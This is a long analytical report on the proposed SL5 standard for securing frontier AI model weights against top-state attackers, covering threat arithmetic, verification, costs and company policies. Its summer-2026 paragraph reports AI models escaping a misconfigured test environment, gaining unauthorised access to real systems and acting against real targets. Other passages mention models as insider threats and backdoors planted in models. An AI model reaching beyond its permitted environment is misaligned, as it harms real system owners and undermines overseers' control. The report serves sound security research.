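The March draft is far from complete. It has 43 controls in ten families, according to a web edition by Thiergart and colleagues, while RAND's version of the much lower SL3 has 262. The draft is shorter because of a decision to publish the controls that take longest to implement first. Later versions are to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's rules for cloud services that handle information classified as secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool, shows how this might look, with a basic set of controls derived from Impact Level 6 and optional additions for a laboratory that treats its AI as a possible insider threat or distrusts its construction firms.

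A familiar format makes SL5 easier to buy, build and audit, but it is not evidence that the controls would stop an OC5 team. The catalogue is used for all kinds of federal systems, and Impact Level 6 is for Secret material, while RAND's benchmark requires protection at the Top Secret level. Only tests by skilled attackers could provide that evidence.

### Revisions, prototypes and support since March 2026

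The public draft has changed little since its release. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists it as still version 0.1, updated on 4 June 2026. The page appears to be from a preview copy of the standard's website, so a later version may exist elsewhere.

The Task Force also plans to produce working prototypes of new security measures, some of them for whole clusters of AI chips. *Lisa Thiergart*, a 2026 profile from the Foresight Institute, describes a group that writes standards, creates proofs of concept and advises laboratories. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article by multipliercg, also reports research and prototyping by the Task Force, and adds that an organisation called Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure clusters. Neither source describes a finished prototype or names a laboratory that has adopted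 the draft. For SL5 to be available in 2028, a large pilot would have to begin soon.

Thiergart and colleagues thank Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, for help with the draft. Their experience makes obvious technical mistakes less likely. According to the acknowledgements, the people thanked do not necessarily endorse the whole document, and their help doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic has agreed to build anything the draft describes.

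Both companies are far from SL5, since the security reviews that Gupta describes put them at or below SL3. Under the Task Force's date, they have two or three years to gain the ability to move up two levels. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, said they would need more support from the US government, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Nevo's proposal is mainly about such support.

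### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo wants the government to develop security tools that agencies or companies could use to protect AI systems from theft, malicious changes and sabotage, at levels up to and including SL5. The White House National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the agencies over the next two to three years, though Nevo thinks each part is worth starting before that coordination exists. In the table, DARPA is the Defense Department's research agency, CISA is the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity and CAISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

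| Area | Main proposals | Agencies that would lead or help |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Teach companies to audit their code, rewrite insecure parts, make formal verification usable by non-specialists | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share government anti-tamper technology, develop AI chips that resist physical attack, map the supply chain | National Science Foundation, DARPA, CISA or CAISI, Commerce Department |
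| Staff | Better screening, tighter limits on access, help for employees who receive threats | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study, pilot and then full-scale construction of SL5 data centres | Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, CAISI |
| Shared operations | Quarterly attack exercises and intelligence about threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

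Several of these proposals would give companies things they can't buy, such as some anti-tamper technology that the government has kept to itself because it is sensitive. In the exercises, state hackers would use real zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and work with insiders' credentials, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Such a test would be much closer to an OC5 attack than any commercial test, and it would help verify SL5, which nobody can confirm from a checklist.

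The data centres are the most expensive part. Agencies would first study whether an SL5 facility is feasible and whether they could convert an existing one. The Defense or Energy Department would then build or fund small pilots that can run models but not train them from scratch. Besides testing the technology, a pilot could serve government customers and, in an emergency, house a model found to be dangerous only after it was trained. Full-scale construction would follow. In his essay for IFP, Nevo puts its cost at "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own the facilities and run them with private partners, much as the Energy Department runs its national laboratories.

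The pilots are a strong point of the plan because they would provide some protection before the large buildings are ready. They would also test the idea on models in use, which the Task Force's isolated network mostly does not cover. The timetable is less convincing. Nevo's two to three years cover the whole effort, and he gives no separate dates for the study, the pilots or the final construction. A large government building project that waits for the results of a pilot could easily take longer than that by itself. He also gives no total budget; the tens of billions cover only the full-scale facilities.

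Nevo's plan differs from the Task Force's mainly in who would act. The Task Force prepares standards and prototypes that laboratories can use voluntarily, while Nevo relies on public money and agencies because he thinks the market will invest too little. The two plans could complement each other, because laboratories know how researchers work, and the government has experience carrying out attacks, shielding technology and legal powers.

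### Three open questions and the 2028/2029 date

Thiergart and colleagues put three unresolved questions at the front of their draft, and each affects the timetable differently.

They do not know whether a company can vet its own staff well enough to protect against a top state. If it can't, it will need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal authority. A laboratory can build faster by spending more, but it can't make a legislature act by 2028. Classified contracts may be quicker, but they could bring in the clearance process that Thiergart called too slow for the industry. This part of the plan needs a political decision well before the laboratory decides to switch to SL5.

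Detecting adversarial data, meaning outside data designed to corrupt or mislead an AI system, is still a research problem. According to the draft, the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and a full solution needs breakthroughs. No one can count on those arriving by 2028. This is less of a problem for RAND's version of SL5, which is about weight theft, because the output cap would still slow a thief who got in through poisoned data. The 2028 date is much harder to defend for the draft's wider aim, which includes protecting models and research from sabotage.

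The last of the three questions is whether even several encryptors in a row can protect a long-distance connection from a top state. For now, the draft requires physical media for any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the output cap. Training one model across several sites involves exchanging huge amounts of data throughout, so the rule might make it impossible. The draft offers one speculative way round this, in which sites train separately by reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) and exchange their updates once a day on physical media. If that doesn't work, a laboratory will need one very large site instead of several smaller ones. It has to know this before it chooses land and orders power equipment, so to open in 2028 it needs the answer almost at once. Doubts about the encryptors would also apply to the lines between data centres and city offices. Without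 those lines, engineers would have to work at the data centre, which Thiergart expects them to refuse.

Two further questions that affect the date appear only in the draft's appendix. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether accelerators that meet the SL5 requirements will be available in time. They also ask whether it means much for a company to certify its own buildings. The draft now allows a company's chief security officer or site security manager to do this, so a company could declare itself ready for SL5 in 2029 based only on its own employee's certification. Government accreditation would be more credible but would add another step that the company doesn't control.

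## The case that no company can hold out against a top state

Some specialists expect a top state to defeat any defense. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, including top states. At the other, some claimed that "no system could ever present a significant hurdle" to an OC5 operation.

If the pessimists are right, SL5 could do harm, because a laboratory that believed it could protect the weights might build a dangerous model. Their case rests on the attacker's advantages rather than on flaws in a particular design, so they would not expect better chips or stricter vetting to change the outcome. The experts also disagreed about output-rate limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective.

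### Methods the defender has never heard of

States have sometimes been decades ahead of published research. Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by tracking how small changes in the input alter the output, became public in the late 1980s. RAND notes that IBM had discovered it by 1974 and that the NSA already knew about it by then. Americans learned during the Second World War that equipment can leak secrets through stray emissions, but the first unclassified paper on the subject did not appear until 1985. A company that relied on published research to plan its security in 1980 would have had no reason to defend against either attack.

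Even an attacker with an unknown method has to move the weights out. A physical cap on outgoing data works the same way whatever flaw let the attacker in, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want one that holds even if every other measure fails. The attacker may get around the capped cable, for instance by having someone carry out a disk. Defenders can search for ways to move a terabyte out of a room, even though they can't search for a technique that nobody outside an intelligence agency has thought of.

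A more ordinary advantage is a stock of zero-days. When WikiLeaks published files stolen from the CIA in 2017, the Washington Post reported that the agency had ways to break into iPhones and Android phones, the main computer operating systems, several makes of router and four web browsers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examines how long such a stock lasts. It drew on rare data on more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, about 40 per cent of them still unknown to the public, as Federal Times reported. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. The median time to build a working exploit (the code that makes use of a flaw) was 22 days. An attacker could therefore spend about three weeks building an exploit and then use it for years.

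RAND's 2024 report, citing the same study, gives a median of five years. The average is higher because a few very old flaws pull it up. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to the key findings in Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*. Neither side can tell whether a given flaw will be short-lived or long-lived. Severe flaws were no more likely to get a quick fix than minor ones, The Intercept reported in 2017.

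Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stock of zero-days within a year. An attacker who starts a year with 50 would still have about 47 at the end. The figure can't safely be projected over longer periods, because at a steady 5.7 per cent a year, half the stock would survive for about 12 years, which is hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years. Herr and Ablon (2017) warn in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rate varies considerably with the time interval chosen.

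The data set has other limits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes it as small and possibly untypical, and notes that it shows when flaws became public, not when a rival agency secretly found them. This last limit matters less here, because a company can fix a flaw only after someone has told the maker about it. The data also end in 2016, before AI models could find flaws at scale. Even in 2017, Brown, an exploit seller at the firm Exodus, thought the numbers were far too high. He put the average shelf life at about a year and the maximum at three in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

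Even on Brown's figures, a top state could maintain its stock of zero-days. It would need about one new zero-day a week to keep 50 that each last a year. According to RAND, one trading platform claimed more than 15,000 submissions over eight years, or about 36 a week, though many were presumably worth little. Chinese law also requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the product's maker.

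### Why one more attack is cheap

RAND thinks it is misleading to measure security against states by what it would cost to break in, as analysts often do. States build hacking tools once, maintain them and use them in many operations. A way to take over the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can attack another company for far less. In an extreme case, a state that had broken a widely used encryption scheme could use the method 10,000 times a year, limited mainly by fear of detection.

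This weakens one argument in the defender's favour, that stealing a model costs more than training one. RAND's upper budget for an OC5 operation is $1 billion, at least five times what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. A state that had to spend all of that on one theft might prefer to train its own model, if it had the chips and engineers. But if it spent most of the money years ago on tools and access that serve many purposes, the theft itself costs little compared with training a model.

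A company can push the price of an attack back up by using unusual systems. An attacker can use a flaw in a common phone or browser against thousands of targets, but a flaw in a small, purpose-built system works against only one, so the attacker pays the whole development cost for a single use. SL5 moves in this direction with sealed devices and in-house software. The risk is that in-house software has more flaws than a product that thousands of specialists have examined. For that reason, RAND advises companies with modest security budgets not to write their own security tools.

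### The arithmetic of layers and repeated attempts

A defender has to close every route, because money spent on one does not make up for a gap in another. Perfect software does not help if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server. If each of the eight independent layers that RAND calls for at SL5 fails half the time, an attacker gets through all eight in one attempt in 256.

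Now suppose that in one attempt in ten the attacker finds a weakness common to all the layers. The chance of success becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.004, or about 10 per cent. The table shows the result for other numbers of layers, again with each layer failing half the time.

| Layers | No common weakness | Common weakness in 1% of attempts | Common weakness in 10% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 33% |
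| 4 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

In the last column, going from eight layers to 16 barely reduces the risk. Making shared weaknesses ten times rarer cuts the risk at eight layers from 10.4 to 1.4 per cent. A company with a limited budget would therefore do better to find out which weaknesses its layers share than to add a ninth layer.

Shared weaknesses have occurred in practice. A single compromise of the software supplier SolarWinds affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA. If two of a company's security layers had relied on products from the affected vendors, the same attack might have weakened both.

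Pessimists also argue that a state can try again. If each operation has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. To keep the risk over ten operations below 5 per cent, the company would have to limit each operation's chance of success to about half a per cent.

SL5 requires a system to stop only "most" top-priority operations, so one that stops 95 per cent of them easily qualifies. The pessimists can therefore be right that a company will probably lose its weights if enough states keep trying, even if the company has reached SL5. But the arithmetic does not support their stronger claim that no system could be a significant hurdle. Against a system that stops 95 per cent of operations, an attacker would need ten attempts for a 40 per cent chance of success, which is a significant hurdle.

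Ten such operations would also be a lot for one state. RAND writes that even the most advanced states carry them out infrequently, though it gives no yearly number. At five a year, a state would have to direct all of them at a single company for two years. Several states that each wanted the same model could reach ten between them without coordinating.

Repeated attempts aren't really independent either. Suppose the 10 per cent in the table is the chance that the system has a common weakness the attacker knows about, and that this stays the same across attempts. If the weakness is there, the first operation succeeds. If it isn't, trying again helps only against the layers themselves, so the total risk over ten operations is about 13 per cent. It would be about 67 per cent if the 10 per cent chance applied separately to each attempt. A failed operation may also alert the defender, though it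 may teach the attacker something too.

Delaying a theft is useful even if the thief eventually succeeds. If better algorithms continue to halve the computing power needed to train an equally capable model every eight months, a thief who needs two extra years will get a model that others can by then match with an eighth of the original computing power. The delay protects a company's commercial lead and a country's lead over its rivals. It gives much less protection against a model that can help someone build a weapon, because that model will be about as dangerous two years later.

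### When the attacker is the company's own government

Most of the defences in the SL5 benchmark assume that the law is on the company's side, so that guards can call the police and courts will punish a bribed employee. A government that wants the weights of a company on its territory can change the law, order staff to cooperate and forbid them to talk about it. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted.

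Democracies apply milder pressure. RAND mentions Sidd Bikkannavar, an American employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. When he returned from Chile, US border officers detained him and pressed him to let them search his NASA phone.

A company that wants SL5 will probably need its government's help, and that help may come with conditions. For example, the NSA used its secret knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher published in the 1970s, without revealing its reasons. It also advised on the key length, allegedly to keep the key short enough for the agency to find by trying every possibility.

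More layers of security cannot overcome this argument, but the argument does not refute SL5, since RAND mostly has foreign states in mind. At best, a company that claims SL5 can claim to be secure against foreign governments as long as its own government leaves it alone.

### What happened to the NSA, the CIA and Natanz

Pessimists can point out that organisations with more money, legal power and experience than any AI company have failed to protect their secrets. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden took and disclosed classified information about the NSA's surveillance. Almost three years later, SecurityWeek notes, the CIA also suffered a theft. According to RAND, Chinese groups have several times been able to use flaws known to the NSA years before they became public, in one case for at least four years. A group can learn of such a flaw by detecting an attack that uses it, so these cases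 do not always mean that somebody broke into the NSA.

The CIA case is the best documented. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016 from a network on which the agency developed hacking tools. The range is so wide because the agency did not monitor what users did on the network. Users also shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable media. The agency learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it.

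An insider committed this theft, and SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, who belong to OC3. The theft is therefore little evidence about whether good security can resist a top state. It does show that an agency full of hacking experts left out precautions that RAND would expect of a company at SL3. The investigators blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. Optimists can argue that such neglect is avoidable, but an AI laboratory under pressure to release its next model could easily develop the same habits.

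One part of the case favours the defender, because investigators concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the network's "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools and their source code. The folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when Gold contained newer ones. Frontier weights are about as large as the folder, and the draft standard relies on that size. However, this is only one example, and the thief was a single employee without a state's resources.

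Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, comes closer to an OC5 operation. It used at least four zero-days. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the malware in. Yahoo News reported that the planners set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and that they had attacked five suppliers beforehand.

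The attack on Natanz is strong evidence that isolation alone does not keep out a determined state. It is weaker evidence about the theft of model weights, because the attackers had to get only a small program in, while a thief would have to get terabytes out. The attack is therefore a more serious warning for the Task Force's version of SL5, which covers sabotage, than for RAND's.

These examples show that top states can beat strong organisations, but not how often they fail, because neither the number of attempts nor the number of successes is known. The known cases leave out many stopped attacks, since an agency that stops one usually keeps quiet so that the attacker doesn't learn how. This makes defence look worse than it is, but the cases also leave out thefts that nobody noticed, which makes it look better. Chance also affects which cases become public. *Wyden Questions Intelligence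 Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, explains that outsiders can read the CIA report because it became evidence in a court case and Wyden then obtained a redacted copy.

### How anyone could know that a company had reached SL5

When a state secretly copies a company's model weights, the company looks the same as one that has lost nothing. After CIA files were stolen and published, the agency's investigators wrote that if the thief had worked for a hostile state and nobody had published the files, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They thought the theft of the vast majority of data on comparable systems might also go unnoticed.

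The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no theft occurred if the company would probably have missed one. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a state has stolen a company's weights. If the company would notice only one such theft in ten, the absence of an alarm lowers the estimate from 50 to 47 per cent. If it would notice nine in ten, the estimate falls to 9 per cent. Better monitoring therefore helps the company catch thefts and also makes the absence of an alarm stronger evidence that none occurred. RAND suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, although many experts consider them ineffective.

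Red-teaming, in which hired specialists attack the system, produces better evidence because the company knows that an attack has taken place. RAND wants the testers to have the system's design, its source code, employees' credentials and almost any other access they ask for. At SL4 and above, the testers must also have experience dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and software inside the protected area must continually try to copy itself and reach the internet. Operators of many classified networks already run this kind of software test. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year, so the tests do find faults in supposedly isolated networks.

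A successful test attack proves that the system is not good enough, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it is. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one operation in 20 would succeed, testers would have to fail 59 times in a row. If each test matched the largest operations RAND considers, the tests could cost $59 billion, which nobody will pay.

RAND's rule that testers examine every layer separately makes the task more manageable. A layer that failed more than half the time would survive five attacks in at most about 3 per cent of cases. Five attacks on each of eight layers would make 40 tests, each much smaller than a test of the whole system. If all 40 attacks failed, the results would support the 0.4 per cent figure, but only if the layers share no weakness. Testers can look for shared weaknesses they know how to recognise, but they can't rule out one that only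 a foreign agency knows about, which is the kind that raised the risk to 10 per cent.

Accreditation only establishes whether an organisation has the controls on a given list. The CIA's network was "certified and accredited" and met all the agency's requirements at the time of the theft, but those requirements didn't include monitoring users. An accreditor with a better list would have caught that gap, but no accreditor can check for a control that isn't on the list. RAND does not require government accreditation at SL5, only equivalent protection.

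Formal verification is the one method that doesn't depend on how clever the testers are. A proof that a device can never send more than a certain number of bits per second through its output port holds for every input, including those that only a state would think of. The difficulty is choosing what to prove. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone leaks data by combining operations that are each authorised. Proofs about individual operations would miss this, so engineers would need a proof that covers all permitted combinations, which is much harder. A proof also covers only the design, so someone still has to check that the factory built the device to that design and that nobody has altered it since.

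A simple output cap is a good candidate for formal verification, but the rest of a laboratory is not, because no proof can guarantee that an employee will resist threats or that a guard will stop an intruder.

RAND asks only for a plausible claim, and that may be the most anyone can establish. The most persuasive evidence would come from exercises with state hackers, which Nevo wants to run. But the hackers' agency would hesitate to use its best methods, since each use risks exposing them, and it would probably classify the results. The public would then have to take the company's and the agency's word that the system had passed.

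## The case that cost and competition are the real obstacle

Some specialists think the engineering for SL5 is manageable but expect no company to finish it alone, because the first to try would fall behind its competitors. If they are right, sealed devices and better chips will not be enough, and rules that bind every competitor will matter more.

### What SL5 would cost in money and research time

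Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times in December 2026 that companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can access. Gupta reports that such steps could slow the development and improvement of models, but gives no figure.

In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If so, a rival with the same budget that ignored SL5 could spend one and a half times as much on everything else. Ladish heads Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI, and in 2022 he was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team. According to a summary that an online forum's staff generated automatically from the talk, SL5 would require five years of research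 and "massive investment". Ladish credited the five-year figure to RAND, said he did not know enough to judge it, and hoped somebody would prove it wrong.

These numbers are weak evidence. Five years from Ladish's talk is early 2029, which is close to the SL5 Task Force's target date, but only someone who started in 2024 would finish by then.

Nevo gives the other available cost figure, "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres. That is a lot even for a leading laboratory, though no longer impossible. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to a notice beside Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). A $30 billion building programme would use nearly half of that round.

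Lost research time is harder to replace, and Anthropic has tried to measure it. Anthropic's archive page *Previous goals* (2026) lists security projects the company considered in February 2026. One was a very small imitation of a secure research site, with isolated networks and physical controls, to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose. Another was a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout research and development. In April, Anthropic's first choices were the imitation site and a method for checking which weights had produced an output, not the confidential-computing study.

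In May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the imitation site, an inventory of parts with preliminary costs and timelines, from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to put the resources into ordinary hardening first because it expected that to improve safety more. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the next one to two years.

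In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for its own safety work, Anthropic (2026) reported that by October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The update gives no figure for the loss in productivity. The tests did not focus on physical security, so a figure from them would probably leave out much of the delay from guarded doors, escorts and hand-carried disks.

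Whether a company can adopt SL5 and stay competitive depends largely on how much SL5 slows it down. The table shows the case of a company that is four months ahead of a rival and adopts SL5 while the rival continues at full speed.

| Loss of research speed | Progress lost in a year | Time until the four-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 3 years 4 months |
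| 20% | 2.4 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 33% | 4 months | 1 year |

A company could tolerate a 5 per cent loss of productivity for years, but with a loss of a third it would lose its lead before the next generation of secure chips arrived. Thiergart and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they call for "productivity-optimised" security standards.

### Why a company buys less security than the country needs

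Nevo argues in his essay for IFP that the market will not produce enough security, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its systems. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, for example, the backdoor does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. Similarly, a company whose model is stolen still has the model and can go on selling it.

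Suppose SL5 would cost a company $30 billion and cut the chance of a theft from 50 to 10 per cent. A theft would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The company's expected saving is 40 per cent of $20 billion, or $8 billion, so it decides not to pay for SL5. The expected saving for the company and everyone else combined is $88 billion, almost three times the price.

The result of this example depends on how much the company itself would lose from a theft. If a theft destroyed a tenth of the value of a company worth $965 billion, the expected saving would be about $39 billion, and the company should pay for SL5 out of self-interest. But the high valuation also raises the cost of delay. If SL5 slowed the company enough that it lost a tenth of its value to competitors, it would lose $97 billion to avoid an expected loss of $39 billion. So for the richest laboratories,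 the externality matters less than the fear of falling behind.

That fear is Nevo's other reason. A company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage, so each company waits for the others. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons". He thought commercial incentives might be enough to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 at some companies, but not SL5.

The record since then fits his prediction fairly well. In February 2024 he guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. In December 2026 the Financial Times' sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Both companies had the money to do more, but RAND did not publish its detailed SL3 controls until August 2026, and the companies had more to protect as they added computing capacity throughout the period.

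The industry's habits are also part of the obstacle. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls its "move fast and break things" attitude incompatible with the security that superintelligence would need. Changing the incentives would not remove such habits at once.

Strong incentives also don't guarantee good security. Ladish's own example is the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost the United States more than $50 billion. The government badly wanted to protect the design, but Chinese hackers broke into less secure contractors and went on from there to others. An AI company that paid for SL5 would have the same problem with its suppliers.

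### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's policy shows how competition affects what a company will promise. Earlier versions committed it to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it met ASL-3, the standard for its most powerful models, alone and at reasonable cost, but doubts it could do the same at higher levels. It also cites the difficulty of proving that a model is dangerous and a political climate hostile to regulation.

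A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, though any company in a race could use it to excuse almost any level of security. Its strength depends on how much a particular safeguard slows the company, which is still unknown for SL5.

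Even Anthropic's recommendations for the industry do not call for SL5. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not help anyone, including users backed by top-tier states, cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but RAND did not design SL4 to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. Security at that level is hard to reconcile with the argument Anthropic wants unless such a state would not make the theft a top priority or has joined a credible international safety regime. Anthropic allows for such a regime and would not require its members to guard their weights against each other.

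The steps the company plans to take in any case are less specific. By 1 January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of spies, sabotage and misbehaving models. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as firm commitments. In the same roadmap, it calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. The most valuable model to steal might therefore exist before the security improvements are finished.

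Anthropic has also narrowed a security requirement when the time came to meet it. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's version history. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but a state that wants model weights would have good reason to recruit an insider.

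Other companies have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers 12 of them and treats the security of model weights as one of the main components. In his essay for IFP, Nevo criticized two. He wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measure, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these policies often, so his descriptions may be out of date.

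The incidents of summer 2026 put pressure on the companies, but mostly over their models' behaviour rather than the security of their weights. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then reported harmful actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the company's account of both. According to the blog rud.is, the institute had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. According to the same blog, Anthropic's August Risk Report discusses the aftermath throughout, including in the appendix on weight security.

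In these cases AI systems reached outside a test environment, while RAND's SL5 is about protecting the weights from theft. Better isolation would help with both. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. It says it did so because its own data centres are growing, and none of the goals is a commitment to reach SL5.

A policy goal from the same update may do more to change the incentives. Anthropic intends to publish options for governments to limit the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain by then why it decided against this. If a government slowed every company, one that adopted SL5 would fall less far behind its competitors, at least those in the same country.

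Companies could also coordinate under shared rules. Some commitments in Version 3.4 apply only if Anthropic is confident that its competitors are taking similar precautions. RAND has outlined three ways to enforce security standards: government rules for developers of high-risk models, a programme that approves developers for federal use, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the laboratories have asked Congress for a "safe harbour", an exemption from antitrust rules, so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft. None of these arrangements would bind a foreign competitor, so companies would still find a large slowdown hard to accept.

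### The argument that less than SL5 is enough

Some people think companies are right not to pay for SL5. A few of RAND's interviewees believed that SL3 would stop every attacker, but that is hard to reconcile with the attack on Natanz. A better argument is that a state would gain too little from stealing the weights to justify the cost of preventing the theft.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that such models trail closed ones by about four months. Someone who steals a closed model therefore gains only about four months over someone who waits for an open one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, went further and said that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. His claim is much weaker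 evidence than Epoch AI's estimate. He made it on a podcast, and The Cipher Brief quotes it in an opinion piece written to promote a secure communications product.

A laboratory with a short lead can lose more of it to SL5 than to theft. With a four-month lead and a 50 per cent chance each year that a theft would wipe it out, a laboratory can expect to lose two months of lead a year. If SL5 prevented every theft but slowed research by more than about 17 per cent, the laboratory would still lose more than two months a year. With a 12-month lead, it would be worse off only if SL5 slowed research by more than 50 per cent.

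A competitor can also acquire much of a model's ability without its weights. The same opinion piece alleges that Chinese laboratories have used networks of accounts to distil American models. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Any model that strangers can use is open to distillation to some extent, however well its maker guards the weights. A distilled copy usually has only some of the original's abilities, but those may be enough for commercial use.

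Ideas leak in other ways. A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Cipher Brief reports that he uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he still worked there. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence operations, along with weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible ways for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to get research secrets.

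Protecting ideas as well as weights would make SL5 even more expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company protecting research secrets at the two highest levels would need shielded and separated workplaces, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think security would conflict with productivity more sharply for research secrets than for weights. A company that isolated its weights but let its researchers talk freely would avoid much of this burden, but a patient competitor could still learn how to build the next model.

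### What a thief gains from the weights themselves

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief a working model at once, unlike stealing an idea. The weights may also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The thief can therefore also gain part of what SL5 for weights supposedly leaves unprotected.

The four-month gap may also understate the problem. If it compares only released models, it misses any stronger model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. The gap could also widen if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, or if American companies found better defences against distillation. A security programme that takes years to build has to suit the gap that exists when it is finished, and nobody can predict that gap with much confidence.

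A short lead may matter far more once AI systems do most AI research. If they made research five times as fast, a laboratory with a four-month lead would be ahead by as much progress as used to take 20 months. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, considers SL5 or better crucial for systems that speed up AI research more than fivefold.

Faster research does not by itself make SL5 more useful for staying ahead of competitors, because each month of delay also means losing five times as much progress. In the example above, the break-even slowdown would still be about 17 per cent. The stronger reason for SL5 at that stage is safety. A laboratory might want to use part of its lead to test a dangerous system before it builds the next one, and it can't do that if a thief already has the same system and is pressing ahead.

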